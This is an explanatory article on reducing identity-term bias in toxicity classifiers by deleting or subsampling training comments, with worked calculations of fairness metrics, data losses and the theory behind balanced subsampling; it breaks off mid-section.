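# Removing training sentences that contain identity terms to reduce bias in text classifiers: effects on disparity, data volume and accuracy

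## What removing identity-term sentences means and how its effects are measured

Text classifiers are programs that sort text into categories, such as toxic and harmless comments. They learn from examples that people have sorted, and they can pick up rules that nobody intended. This problem became widely known through a case at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for online discussion. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reported that early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier gave unreasonably high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". One remedy is to delete training sentences that contain identity terms, which are words that name or signal a social group.

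The training data were 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in 0.5% of comments overall. The classifier had wrongly learned from this imbalance to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity.

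According to Google's later account, the model had done well on its test data and the team had audited the raters' labels, yet users still found that it flagged harmless comments with identity terms. A second audit showed that the labels were right and that most of the training comments naming a race, religion or gender were toxic. The data had too few harmless comments about the same groups. The counts that Dixon and colleagues published vary more from term to term than this account suggests. "Black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, and "atheist" was slightly rarer among toxic comments than overall.

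Jigsaw offered its classifiers to publishers and researchers through Perspective API, which will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Other models have made the same error. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, includes a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but Gemma-2-9B did not. This is one example, and none of the three models is recent.

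### Training examples and what a "sentence" is

A training example is a piece of text and its label, and the possible labels are the classes. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model's predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Dixon and colleagues trained their networks on the Wikipedia comments. Many later experiments instead start from a model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of English from books and Wikipedia, and continue its training on a smaller set of labelled examples. This is called fine-tuning. The classifier usually gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and whoever uses it picks a threshold above which a text counts as toxic.

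The word "sentence" is misleading in this literature. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that eliminates all sentences containing certain words. On a set of 159,571 Wikipedia comments, the method deleted whole comments, including any sentences in them that mentioned no group, and the number of training examples fell by about 6,000.

Dixon and colleagues wrote a list of 51 identity terms by hand. A word search with such a list misses comments that discuss a group in other terms, such as "people who do not believe in any god". Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) give this example in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, where they had human raters record which groups a comment refers to. Slurs need separate handling because a slur can reasonably count as evidence that a comment is toxic. In *Bridging Fairness and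 Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) therefore excluded comments that refer to a group by a slur.

### Forms of the remedy

Sentence removal deletes every training example that contains a listed identity term, either in all classes or in only one. Balanced subsampling deletes examples only from over-represented combinations of group and class, until the combinations are equal in size or proportion.

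Suppose that 100 comments in a training set mention "gay", 60 of them toxic and 40 harmless, while one in five of the other comments is toxic. Sentence removal deletes all 100, so the classifier trains on no examples of the word, although a fine-tuned model keeps whatever it learned about the word during pretraining on general text. If the developer deletes only the 60 toxic comments, the word appears only in harmless comments, which reverses the imbalance. Balanced subsampling could randomly delete 50 of the 60 toxic comments, leaving 10 toxic and 40 harmless. One in five comments containing the word would then be toxic, the same share as elsewhere, so the word would no longer predict the class.

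A stricter version of balanced subsampling equalises sizes as well as shares. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) cut every combination of class and attribute down to the size of the smallest one.

Other remedies keep the comments:

- Word removal deletes or masks the identity term and leaves the rest of the comment in place.
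- Replacement substitutes another word for the term, such as a near-synonym or a broader word.
- Reweighting keeps every comment but makes some count for more than others in training.
- Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of comments with the identity term swapped for another.

Dixon and colleagues themselves deleted nothing and instead added harmless text that contained the affected words.

### Measuring the errors

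The scores below are invented to compare two classifiers that flag any comment scoring 0.5 or more. Classifier A scores comments as more toxic when they contain "gay". Classifier B shows a possible result of retraining without the comments that contain the word.

| Four comments of each kind | Scores from A | Scores from B |
|---|---|---|
| Mention "gay", harmless | 0.30, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.60 |
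| Mention "gay", toxic | 0.75, 0.88, 0.92, 0.96 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.70, 0.85 |
| No identity term, harmless | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.55 | the same |
| No identity term, toxic | 0.58, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90 | the same |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that a classifier wrongly flags. For classifier A, it is three in four among comments that mention "gay" and one in four among the others, a false positive rate gap of 50 percentage points. For classifier B, it is one in four in both groups, so the gap is zero. The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that a classifier misses. Classifier A misses none, while classifier B misses half of those that mention "gay" and none of the others.

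Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a standard called equalized odds, which requires both rates to match across groups. In the notation of probability, with the bar read as "given that":

P(flagged | harmless, mentions "gay") = P(flagged | harmless, no identity term)

P(flagged | toxic, mentions "gay") = P(flagged | toxic, no identity term)

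Classifier A breaks the first condition and classifier B breaks the second. Dixon and colleagues combined the results for a long list of terms into one number for each kind of error. For false positives, they added up the absolute differences between the overall rate and the rate for each term, and they did the same for false negatives. *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the two sums as common measures of bias in hate speech models.

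Rates like these depend on the threshold. If a moderator raises the threshold for A from 0.5 to 0.87, A flags no harmless comments in either group, so the gap in false positive rates falls to zero even though the model has not changed. At that threshold, A misses one in four toxic comments that mention "gay" and three in four of the other toxic comments. Borkan and colleagues therefore developed measures that don't require a threshold. These are based on the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

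Subgroup AUC applies this to the comments that mention one group. The comments that mention "gay" form 16 pairs of one harmless and one toxic comment. A ranks 15 of them correctly, so its subgroup AUC is 0.94. A does well on this measure because it raises the scores of both harmless and toxic comments and mostly keeps their order. Dixon and colleagues had warned that AUC within a group can miss this kind of shift, using made-up scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". Their hypothetical model gave much higher scores to all comments containing "short", yet the AUC within each set was 0.93. It fell to 0.79 when the three sets were combined.

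Two companion measures detect such a shift by comparing comments about the group with the background, meaning the comments that do not mention it. BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic) is the share of pairs in which a classifier scores a toxic background comment above a harmless comment about the group. Classifier A gets only 10 of 16 such pairs right. BPSN falls when a classifier over-flags harmless comments about the group. BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive") is the share of pairs in which a classifier scores a toxic comment about the group above a harmless background comment, and it falls when a classifier misses abuse that mentions the group.

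Perspective and A show the same pattern. Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective on 77,000 short sentences built from templates. For "gay", the first version scored 0.98 on subgroup AUC, 0.57 on BPSN and 1.0 on BNSP. A later version, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless examples, scored 1.0, 0.84 and 1.0.

Worst-group accuracy, a simpler measure, is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. Idrissi and colleagues use "group" to mean a combination of class and attribute, so the invented table has four groups, one per row.

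| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate gap | 50 points | 0 |
| False negative rate gap | 0 | 50 points |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| BPSN | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| BNSP | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 25% | 50% |

The two classifiers have the same overall accuracy. B is better on the false positive rate gap, BPSN and worst-group accuracy, but worse on every measure that involves toxic comments about gay people. A developer who reported only the measures on which B is better would call the retraining a success.

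Real experiments produce such reversals too. *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* (Bikkanur and Zorian, 2019) compares BERT models trained with and without comments about identity groups. Leaving these comments out of training raised BPSN for comments about gay people from 0.87 to 0.94 but lowered BNSP from 0.97 to 0.93.

Wang and colleagues tested six debiasing methods on BERT and found that none improved every fairness measure for every kind of bias. One measure, individual unfairness, is how much the model's score changes when a comment's identity term is replaced with another group's. For race, counterfactual augmentation cut the average change from 3.17 to 0.50. But the gap in false positive rates between comments about black and white people grew from 0.5 to 5.9 percentage points, and the gap in false negative rates grew from 10.0 to 18.5. A model's scores can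 therefore depend very little on the identity term while its errors become more unequal on the comments people actually write about each group.

The choice of test comments also affects the measured gap. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current large language models on HateCheck, a suite of short test statements. The suite includes 421 templates that are worded identically for seven groups. On the full suite, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical wordings, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Much of the original gap came from reclaimed slurs, which the suite contains only for some groups.

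For false negatives, however, two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points, even though all four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements) above 0.95. Templates allow this kind of controlled comparison, but they are simpler than real comments. Borkan and colleagues found more bias, and more variation between groups, in real comments than in their template sentences.

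### Equal errors or no use of the attribute

A reliance count is the number of identity terms among the words that most influence a classifier's predictions, whereas the measures so far are based on its mistakes. Greco and colleagues examined the 400 words that most influenced a Wikipedia toxicity classifier to predict "toxic" and found that 93 referred to protected attributes, which are characteristics, such as race, sex or religion, on which the law forbids or limits discrimination.

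The two kinds of measure serve different aims. Equalized odds requires equal error rates across groups. It allows predictions to differ between groups to the extent that the true labels differ, so a perfectly accurate classifier always satisfies it. Greco and colleagues aim for "fairness through unawareness", meaning that a classifier is fair if it does not explicitly use protected attributes to make decisions. They argue that regulation is moving towards requiring this, and give the example of software that screens job applications. For text, they relax the rule to let a classifier use identity words where the task requires it.

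Hardt and colleagues reject unawareness as ineffective because other features often reveal the attribute. Training data without the word "Muslim" can still contain "headscarf", for example. Greco and colleagues partly address this by drawing their word list from the words that most influence the classifier, and their procedure did mark "headscarf" as a term for religion. However, it can catch only single-word proxies that rank high enough to make the list.

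Equalized odds also has a limitation, which Hardt and colleagues acknowledge. It depends only on predictions, true labels and group membership, so it cannot show how a classifier reached a decision. A classifier could meet the standard and still treat "gay" as evidence of toxicity if something else in the comments containing that word offset the effect on their scores.

The harm from unequal errors also depends on how a classifier is used. Dixon and colleagues imagine one that scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold. If a website deletes comments above the threshold, people who want to discuss gay life lose theirs. If moderators instead use the scores to decide which comments to review first, these people's comments may be published sooner than everyone else's. If the site publishes reviewed comments in batches, the bias may affect nobody. Dixon and colleagues therefore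 use "bias" to describe the model and "unfairness" to describe the effects of using it.

Wang and colleagues found that the influence of identity terms on a classifier's predictions was an unreliable guide to which model was fairest. They tested seven variants of each BERT-type model and four prompting set-ups for each larger language model. They measured how strongly identity terms influenced each variant's predictions on one set of comments, then checked whether the variants with the least influence were the fairest on another set. The influence scores were good at identifying individual biased predictions within one model, but for choosing between models, measuring individual unfairness directly on the first set worked better. For gaps in error rates, neither the influence scores nor the gaps on the first set predicted the gaps on the second better than chance. The first sets held only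 500 comments for race and gender and 200 for religion, and a small difference in error-rate gaps between two classifiers on a test of that size is weak evidence that one is fairer.

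## How unequal mentions teach a false rule, and how much data each form of removal discards

Civil Comments was a commenting platform used by independent English-language news sites. Its archive holds about 1.8 million comments from 2015 to 2017. Human raters judged them all for toxicity and also labeled 405,130 of them for the identities they mention. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) sorted this labeled subset into four cells, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters found it toxic or very toxic.

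| | Toxic | Non-toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an identity | 33,833 | 192,401 | 14.95% |
| Mentions none | 12,202 | 166,694 | 6.82% |
| All | 46,035 | 359,095 | 11.36% |

Comments that mention an identity ("identity comments") are more than twice as likely to be toxic as other comments. These four counts are enough to work out what a simple classifier learns and how much data each form of deletion discards.

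### From unequal counts to a weight

Logistic regression is a classifier that gives each feature of a text a weight, adds up the weights of the features present, and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose that its only feature is m, which equals 1 if a comment mentions an identity and 0 if it doesn't:

ln(P(toxic) / P(non-toxic)) = b + w × m

The ratio in the brackets is the odds of toxicity, b sets the starting level for every comment, and w is the weight of a mention. Training looks for the values of b and w that make the raters' labels most probable. With a single yes-or-no feature, the best fit reproduces the two observed toxicity rates exactly, so both values follow from the table:

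b = ln(12,202 / 166,694) ≈ −2.61

b + w = ln(33,833 / 192,401)

w = ln(0.1758 / 0.0732) = ln(2.40) ≈ 0.88

A mention therefore multiplies the odds of toxicity by 2.40, whatever the rest of the comment contains. A harmless comment that names a group scores 15% instead of 6.8%. That is still below a flagging threshold of 50%, but real classifiers combine many features. If the weight stayed at 0.88 in a larger model, a harmless comment that scored 30% on its other words would rise to 51% with the mention and be flagged. The same would happen to any comment that scored between about 29% and 50% on its other words. In practice the weight would change somewhat, because other words would account for part of the difference between the two groups.

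For some words, the false rule is much stronger than the average over all identities. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, counted individual terms in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had released. Of the 868 comments containing "gay", 57.4% were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. The same calculation gives "gay" a weight of about 2.6, enough to raise a comment's predicted probability of being toxic from just over 7% to 50%. Of the 1,123 comments containing "black", 13.1% were toxic, which gives a weight of only about 0.35.

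### In what sense the rule is false

The rule correctly describes the sample, in which comments that mention an identity are more often toxic. But it is false as a reason for the label, because naming a group does not make a comment rude. *Competency Problems* (2021), a theoretical paper on flaws in language datasets, takes a much stricter position. It assumes that in a language understanding task, no single feature should carry any information about the label on its own.

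Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tested this idea on a toy grammar and found that correlation is a poor guide to which features are harmful. A word can correlate with a label even if changing the word would never change the label, and it can be uncorrelated even if changing it would. Since nearly every word correlates with the label to some extent, he concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject. Identity terms in toxicity data are one of the easier cases to judge, at least if slurs are excluded.

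Zhang and colleagues apply the strict condition to identity terms only. In their ideal set of comments, the share of toxic comments is the same whichever identity a comment mentions:

P(toxic | identity mentioned) = P(toxic)

They assume that social prejudice produced the real dataset from this ideal one by keeping some combinations of label and identity more often than others. This makes the goal convenient to define, but it is a strong assumption. If people direct more abuse at some groups than at others, even a random sample of comments will violate the condition.

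Collecting more comments in the same way does not help. *Competency Problems* proves that any bias in data collection makes statistically significant false correlations more likely as the dataset grows. In the Civil Comments example, the weight is 0.88 with a standard error of about 0.011, so chance cannot explain it. With ten times as many comments from the same source, the standard error would shrink to about 0.0035, but the weight would stay at about 0.88.

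### Four ways to delete comments

The table below applies four deletion schemes to the same counts.

| What the developer deletes | Comments lost | Toxic comments lost | Share toxic afterwards | Weight of a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 11.4% | 0.88 |
| All identity comments | 56% | 73% | 6.8% | not learned |
| All toxic identity comments | 8% | 73% | 3.3% | negative, without limit |
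| Toxic identity comments until the rates match | 5% | 43% | 6.8% | 0 |
| Comments from the three larger cells until all four are equal | 88% | 47% | 50% | 0 |

**Deleting all identity comments** removes 226,234 of the 405,130 comments. It removes a larger share of toxic comments than of non-toxic ones because toxic comments mention a group more often. Only 12,202 toxic comments remain to train the classifier, and raters linked none of them to an identity.

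**Deleting only the toxic identity comments** removes only 8% of the data, but it loses the same toxic examples as deleting all identity comments, and it reverses the false rule. All 192,401 remaining identity comments are harmless, so in the training data a mention always means that a comment is harmless. A more negative weight on mentions always fits these data slightly better, so training keeps lowering the weight until the developer stops it or a penalty on large weights does. When one of the four counts is zero, a common correction is to add half a comment to each, which gives a weight of about −10.2. With that weight, a comment that was 99% likely to be toxic based on its other words would score 0.35% if it mentioned a group.

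The classifier would miss abuse that names its target. In Reichert and colleagues' tests, a neural network was worst at ranking comments when its training data contained no toxic comments with identity terms. Greco and colleagues used one-sided deletion for a sentiment classifier. They deleted sentences with identity terms linked to negative predictions from the negative examples only, and sentences with identity terms linked to positive predictions from the positive examples only.

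**Matching the rates** deletes comments from the same cell but stops earlier. As the developer removes toxic identity comments at random, the weight falls from 0.88, reaches zero, and then turns negative. It reaches zero when the odds of toxicity are equal in both groups, so the number to keep is:

192,401 × 12,202 / 166,694 ≈ 14,084

The developer deletes the other 19,749. After 25,000 deletions, the weight would already be about −0.47. This form of balanced subsampling discards the least data of the four, but the 5% it removes is all toxic comments, which amounts to 43% of that scarce class.

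A classifier that gives zero weight to identity mentions as a whole can also still learn rules about individual identities. Borkan and colleagues give toxicity rates by group for the same collection: 15.0% for comments that mention men, 13.7% for women and 28.4% for gay people. If thinning removes the same proportion of toxic comments about every group, the rate falls to about 6.9% for men and 6.2% for women, both close to the 6.8% among comments that mention no identity. For gay people it falls only to about 14%, still twice the rate for comments that mention no identity. To remove that rule as well, the developer has to thin the comments about each group separately, which is awkward when one comment mentions several groups.

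**Making all four cells equal** leaves 12,202 comments in each, or 48,808 in total. Almost all of the discarded comments are harmless, and 93% of the harmless comments are lost. Half of the remaining training comments are toxic, so b rises to zero and a comment with no informative words scores 50%. If the threshold stays the same, the classifier will flag far more harmless comments of every kind. The developer can correct for this by raising the threshold or by subtracting about 2.05 from the log-odds, which restores the original balance of toxic and harmless comments. Reichert and colleagues avoided most of the loss by making each cell 50,000 comments. Neither toxic cell holds that many, so they oversampled and added comments that a program had paraphrased from templates.

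### What a classifier knows about a word it never sees

When every identity comment is gone, m equals 0 in all the training examples. Training adjusts a weight according to the errors on examples where its feature is present:

adjustment to w ∝ sum over all comments of (label − predicted probability) × m

Every term in this sum is zero, so the weight keeps its initial value. In a logistic regression whose weights all start at zero, the classifier therefore treats a mention as irrelevant, which is the desired result. But deleting every mention also leaves the classifier with no examples from which to learn the difference between harmless and abusive uses of the word. Dixon and colleagues had already identified a shortage of such examples as part of the original problem. Their neural network could in principle use context, but with too few examples it had "no error signal" that would require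 it to distinguish between the two uses.

A pretrained model has already learned associations with words such as "gay", and fine-tuning on data without those words provides no examples to correct these associations. Fine-tuning can still change the scores of comments containing "gay", because it changes parts of the network that all words share, but these changes will not necessarily make the scores more accurate.

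Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, tested deletion on two versions of BERT, one pretrained and one starting from random weights. From just under 130,000 Wikipedia comments, they randomly deleted a share of those that mentioned each of 25 identity terms, either from the whole set or from the toxic comments only. Deletion seemed to reduce bias only in the model without pretraining, and only when they removed every mention. They also report that their model classified the single word "gay" as toxic.

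The four counts help explain why the deletion had to be complete. If a developer randomly deletes 90% of identity comments from both classes, the ratio of toxic to harmless ones does not change. The training set loses half its comments, but the weight is still 0.88. Similarly, Baksi and colleagues observed that a few mentions were enough for the model without pretraining to show the same biases as the pretrained one.

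The paper's hypothesis about the pretrained model is that people often use "gay" as an insult on the web and that BERT learned the association there. But BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, so the origin of the association is less clear than this suggests. The paper describes its measure as a ratio of false positive rates, but its formula instead compares the rates at which the classifier misses toxic comments.

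In similar, earlier experiments, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that simple changes to how often words and labels occur together in the fine-tuning data were ineffective after pretraining. In a talk on the paper, they called curating those data more promising than trying to remove bias from the pretrained model, but warned that pretrained models can still pass on prejudices. Salman, Jain and colleagues found that biases can persist when a model pretrained on one dataset is adapted to another, even if the second dataset has been explicitly corrected. Their settings included pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the problem also affects image models.

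Deletion is still useful for a pretrained model, because it stops the fine-tuning data from adding a further 0.88, or 2.6 for "gay", to whatever association the model already has. It cannot supply the harmless examples that would reduce that association, but matching the rates can, because it leaves 192,401 harmless identity comments in the training set alongside 14,084 toxic ones.

### Why the cost varies so much

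The figure of 56% depends heavily on how the dataset's makers chose and labelled the comments. Borkan and colleagues, who created the dataset, used earlier models to preselect some of the 405,130 comments so that raters would see identity content often, although Reichert and colleagues describe the comments as randomly selected. The toxicity rates fit preselection, since 11.4% of the labelled comments are toxic but only 8.0% of the full collection.

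If the toxicity rates of 14.95% and 6.82% hold throughout the full collection, an overall rate of 8.0% implies that about one comment in seven mentions an identity. Deleting all of these would remove about 15% of the comments and 27% of the toxic ones. The preselection may also have changed the rates within each group, so these figures show only how far the loss could fall. A developer using the full collection would also need another way to find the mentions, because about 1.4 million comments have no identity labels.

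The number of identity comments also depends on how a mention is defined. Reichert and colleagues counted a comment as an identity comment if even one rater marked an identity. Up to ten people, and occasionally more, labelled each comment, so for some of the 226,234 identity comments, only one rater may have seen a reference to a group. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) instead counts an identity as present only if a majority of raters marked it.

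Idrissi and colleagues used a narrower version of the dataset that covers eight groups: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religions. This version comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models on data that differ from their training data. *WILDS* merged some identities into larger groups to estimate accuracy more reliably, and left out psychiatric illness for lack of data. The training set has 17,784 toxic and 90,337 harmless comments that mention one of the eight groups, and 12,731 toxic and 148,186 harmless comments that don't.

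| | Any identity, any rater | Eight groups |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a mention before deletion | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Deleting all identity comments: comments lost | 56% | 40% |
| Deleting all identity comments: toxic comments lost | 73% | 58% |
| Matching the rates: comments lost | 5% | 4% |
| Matching the rates: toxic comments lost | 43% | 33% |
| Four equal cells: comments lost | 88% | 81% |

The false rule is almost as strong under the narrower definition, but every removal scheme discards less data. The reduction is largest for deleting all mentions, which discards every comment that contains one.

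Deletion can discard very little data when the list of words is short and the words are rare. Deleting all 868 Wikipedia comments with "gay" would remove one of the strongest false rules in those data and about 3% of the toxic examples. Deleting every comment with "gay", "homosexual", "Mexican", "blind" or "black" would remove at most 1.6% of the data. Greco and colleagues used a much longer list and lost 3.8% of their training comments. But they warn that "he" and "she" are so common in biographies that deleting every sentence with a protected word could exclude most of the dataset.

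The scarcity of each class also matters. Only 11% of the Civil Comments examples are toxic, so deleting a toxic comment is a larger loss than deleting a harmless one. A developer could instead match the rates by deleting harmless comments that mention no identity until 15% of the comments in both groups are toxic. That takes 97,304 deletions, or 24% of the data, nearly five times as many as thinning the toxic identity comments. But it keeps all 46,035 toxic examples and also brings the weight to zero. Which method is better depends on whether toxic examples or examples in general are in shorter supply.

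Small hate speech datasets have fewer examples to spare for either form of removal. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts*, assembled data from four platforms, and hateful posts were a small minority in each. The set from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, had 1,192 hateful messages among 10,448. "Black", "white" and "jews" were among the ten pieces of text most strongly associated with its hateful class. Deleting every message with these words would remove many of the 1,192 hateful examples.

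### What a list of terms gets wrong

The worked example relies on people who read each comment. Most developers use a word list, which introduces errors in both directions.

Some listed words often have nothing to do with a social group. Greco and colleagues contrast a comment about black people getting hired with "I bought a new black desk". Their method deletes both. When they labelled the words again with up to ten example sentences for context, the results overlapped by 75% with those for the words alone, and some contradicted each other. Longer lists increase the risk of deleting unrelated comments. *Ruddit* (2021), a set of Reddit comments scored for offensiveness, comes with an analysis that extends Dixon and colleagues' terms. The resulting list contains "straight", "old", "young", "blind", "white", "man" and "American". The list was reasonable for that analysis, but a developer who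 used it for deletion would lose comments about straight lines, old cars and blind dates. Ambiguous uses also distort the counts. If most comments with "black" are about colours, the word can look nearly balanced even though comments about black people are not.

Lists also miss phrases such as "same-sex marriage", another of Borkan and colleagues' examples. They can miss plurals too, and Ramponi and Tonelli found "jew" and "jews", and "muslim" and "muslims", as separate signals of the hateful class. When Greco and colleagues looked for protected words among those that most influenced their classifier, a ready-made dictionary identified only 9, about a tenth as many as a language model did.

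Missed words matter most when they are proxies, such as "headscarf" for "Muslim". If comments with "headscarf" are also mostly toxic, deleting those with "Muslim" may lead the classifier to give "headscarf" more weight, since it can no longer use "Muslim" to predict the labels.

Baksi and colleagues found evidence of this in a different task, predicting people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. They balanced the data by undersampling biographies with the more common pronoun in each occupation, but this did not change the bias of pretrained BERT. The biographies already had their pronouns removed, so the model must have been using other words. They then used BERT's internal representations to find words close to "he" and "she", and removed the 75 nearest that were common in the data. After retraining, the pretrained model's bias fell for every occupation. They removed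 words rather than sentences, but the result shows that removing a short list of obvious terms can leave a lot of information behind.

Even if a developer balanced every word on a complete list, combinations of those words could still predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrate this with four training examples for a sentiment classifier, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once in each class, so no single word predicts the label. But a classifier can memorise the pairs, and it will then get "not very good" wrong because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Similarly, a developer can balance "gay" perfectly between toxic and non-toxic comments while a phrase containing it remains far more common in the toxic ones.

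Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that if a developer also balances every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, nothing remains from which a classifier could learn the task. They accept that balancing can remove some false correlations and improve a model, but they doubt that it can remove all the false ones and still leave enough of the useful ones. For identity terms, a developer has to decide which words and phrases to balance, and Eisenstein's argument applies again, because the developer cannot make that choice from the counts alone.

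## The mathematics of when a smaller balanced training set does better

Idrissi and colleagues found that balanced subsampling could match more elaborate methods on worst-group accuracy, even though it discards training data, which normally makes a classifier less accurate. A "group" is again a combination of label and attribute, and a "minority" is a group with few training examples, whoever the comments are about. Among the 868 Wikipedia comments containing "gay", for example, the roughly 370 harmless ones are the minority.

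Standard learning theory does not explain why a smaller balanced training set does better. One common kind of guarantee is an upper limit on the error of the worst classifier among all those that label every training example correctly. Deleting examples can only add classifiers to this set, so the guarantee gets weaker. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) instead studied the particular classifier that training produces.

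### How a large class moves the boundary

A set of training examples is linearly separable if some straight boundary puts every example on its correct side. There are usually many such boundaries. Logistic regression, if trained for long enough in small steps, approaches the one that leaves the widest gap on both sides, called the maximum-margin classifier. With a single feature, this boundary lies halfway between the two closest examples of opposite classes, and no other example affects it.

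Suppose that the one feature is a rudeness score. The training set has 10,000 harmless comments with scores centred on −4 and 100 toxic comments with scores centred on 4. Both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The two classes mirror each other, so a boundary at 0 gives them equal error rates. The largest of n draws from a standard Gaussian is roughly √(2 ln n):

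√(2 ln 10,000) ≈ 4.3

√(2 ln 100) ≈ 3.0

The harmless comments therefore reach up to about 0.3, and the toxic ones reach down to about 1.0. The boundary falls halfway between them, at about 0.6, closer to the toxic class. It misses 3.8 in 10,000 new toxic comments, compared with 0.3 in 10,000 for a boundary at 0.

If the developer randomly deletes 9,900 harmless comments, both classes extend about 3.0 standard deviations from their centres, and the boundary returns to 0 on average. The boundary still varies by about 0.3 between random samples. It varied almost as much before the deletion, because the most extreme of the 100 toxic comments already caused most of the chance variation.

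These figures are a leading-order approximation. The exact average maxima are about 3.85 and 2.51, which gives a shift of 0.67. The calculation also assumes that the classes are separable, with centres far enough apart that their extremes do not meet. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' Gaussian theorems, this distance must grow as the majority class grows. If the classes overlap, many more examples affect the boundary and the calculation no longer applies.

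The shifted boundary also does better than the boundary at 0 when new comments have the same mix as the training data, 100 harmless to one toxic. It makes about 5.5 errors per million comments, compared with 32. The best boundary for that mix is at ln(100)/8 ≈ 0.58, very close to where training put it. Part of the puzzle therefore comes from judging a classifier on a different mix from the one it was trained on. Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, describe the problem as one where the developer has data with unequal classes but wants a classifier that does well when the classes are equal.

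### Why the tails matter

The boundary moved because the most extreme of 10,000 Gaussian draws tends to lie further from the mean than the most extreme of 100. A uniform distribution has no tails, since all values between two limits are equally likely and none lie outside them. On an interval of length 1, the closest of 100 draws comes within about 0.01 of the end, and the closest of 10,000 comes within about 0.0001. The boundary therefore shifts by only 0.005, or less than 0.02 standard deviations.

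Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that subsampling makes no difference with uniformly distributed data, but their proof shows something slightly weaker. It shows that the full data do at least as well as the balanced subset with a probability of at least about 1 in 16, however large the dataset. This rules out a guarantee that subsampling will almost certainly help, like the one they prove for Gaussian data.

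Modeling identity terms requires two features, one for rudeness and one for whether a comment mentions the identity group. The two majority groups of comments are toxic ones with a mention and harmless ones without, while the two minority groups are toxic ones without a mention and harmless ones with one. The imbalance now tilts the decision boundary instead of shifting it, so the classifier uses a mention as evidence of toxicity.

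The tilt has a geometric explanation. Each group's examples fill a disc whose radius is the distance from the centre to the most extreme examples. The centres of the toxic majority and minority discs are some distance apart along the mention feature. If the majority's radius exceeds the minority's by more than that distance, the majority disc completely covers the minority disc, and training gives the same boundary as it would without those minority examples.

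With 10,000 and 100 examples, the radii differ by about 1.3, so the centres can be at most 1.3 standard deviations apart. If they are 1.2 apart and the classes are still centred on −4 and 4, the tilt raises the minority groups' error from 3.2 to 5.5 in 100,000. The theorem applies only when the attribute signal is weak, and in this example the harm is small. A listed word is a strong signal, because it is either present or absent. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing one way imbalance can cause harm than for estimating the harm from identity terms.

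Chaudhuri and colleagues also checked their theory on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds usually match the species, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that includes few blond men. They retrained only the last layer of networks fine-tuned on all the images, using equal numbers of images from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. Average accuracy rose by 4 points on Waterbirds and fell by 4 on CelebA. The results were similar when they reduced the network's 2,048 features to four, and on Waterbirds the main features had tails that did not look uniform. These results are consistent with the theory, but the experiment did not vary the tails, so it cannot show that the tails caused the improvement.

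### How much any method can gain from majority examples

The geometric argument compares subsampling only with ordinary training on all the data. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023) examined whether any method could make better use of the majority examples.

A method's excess risk is its error rate on test data with equal numbers from each group, minus the error rate of the best possible classifier. Its worst-case excess risk is its excess risk on the problem where it does worst by this measure. The minimax excess risk is the lowest worst-case excess risk that any method can achieve. A method is minimax optimal if it reaches that level, here up to a constant factor.

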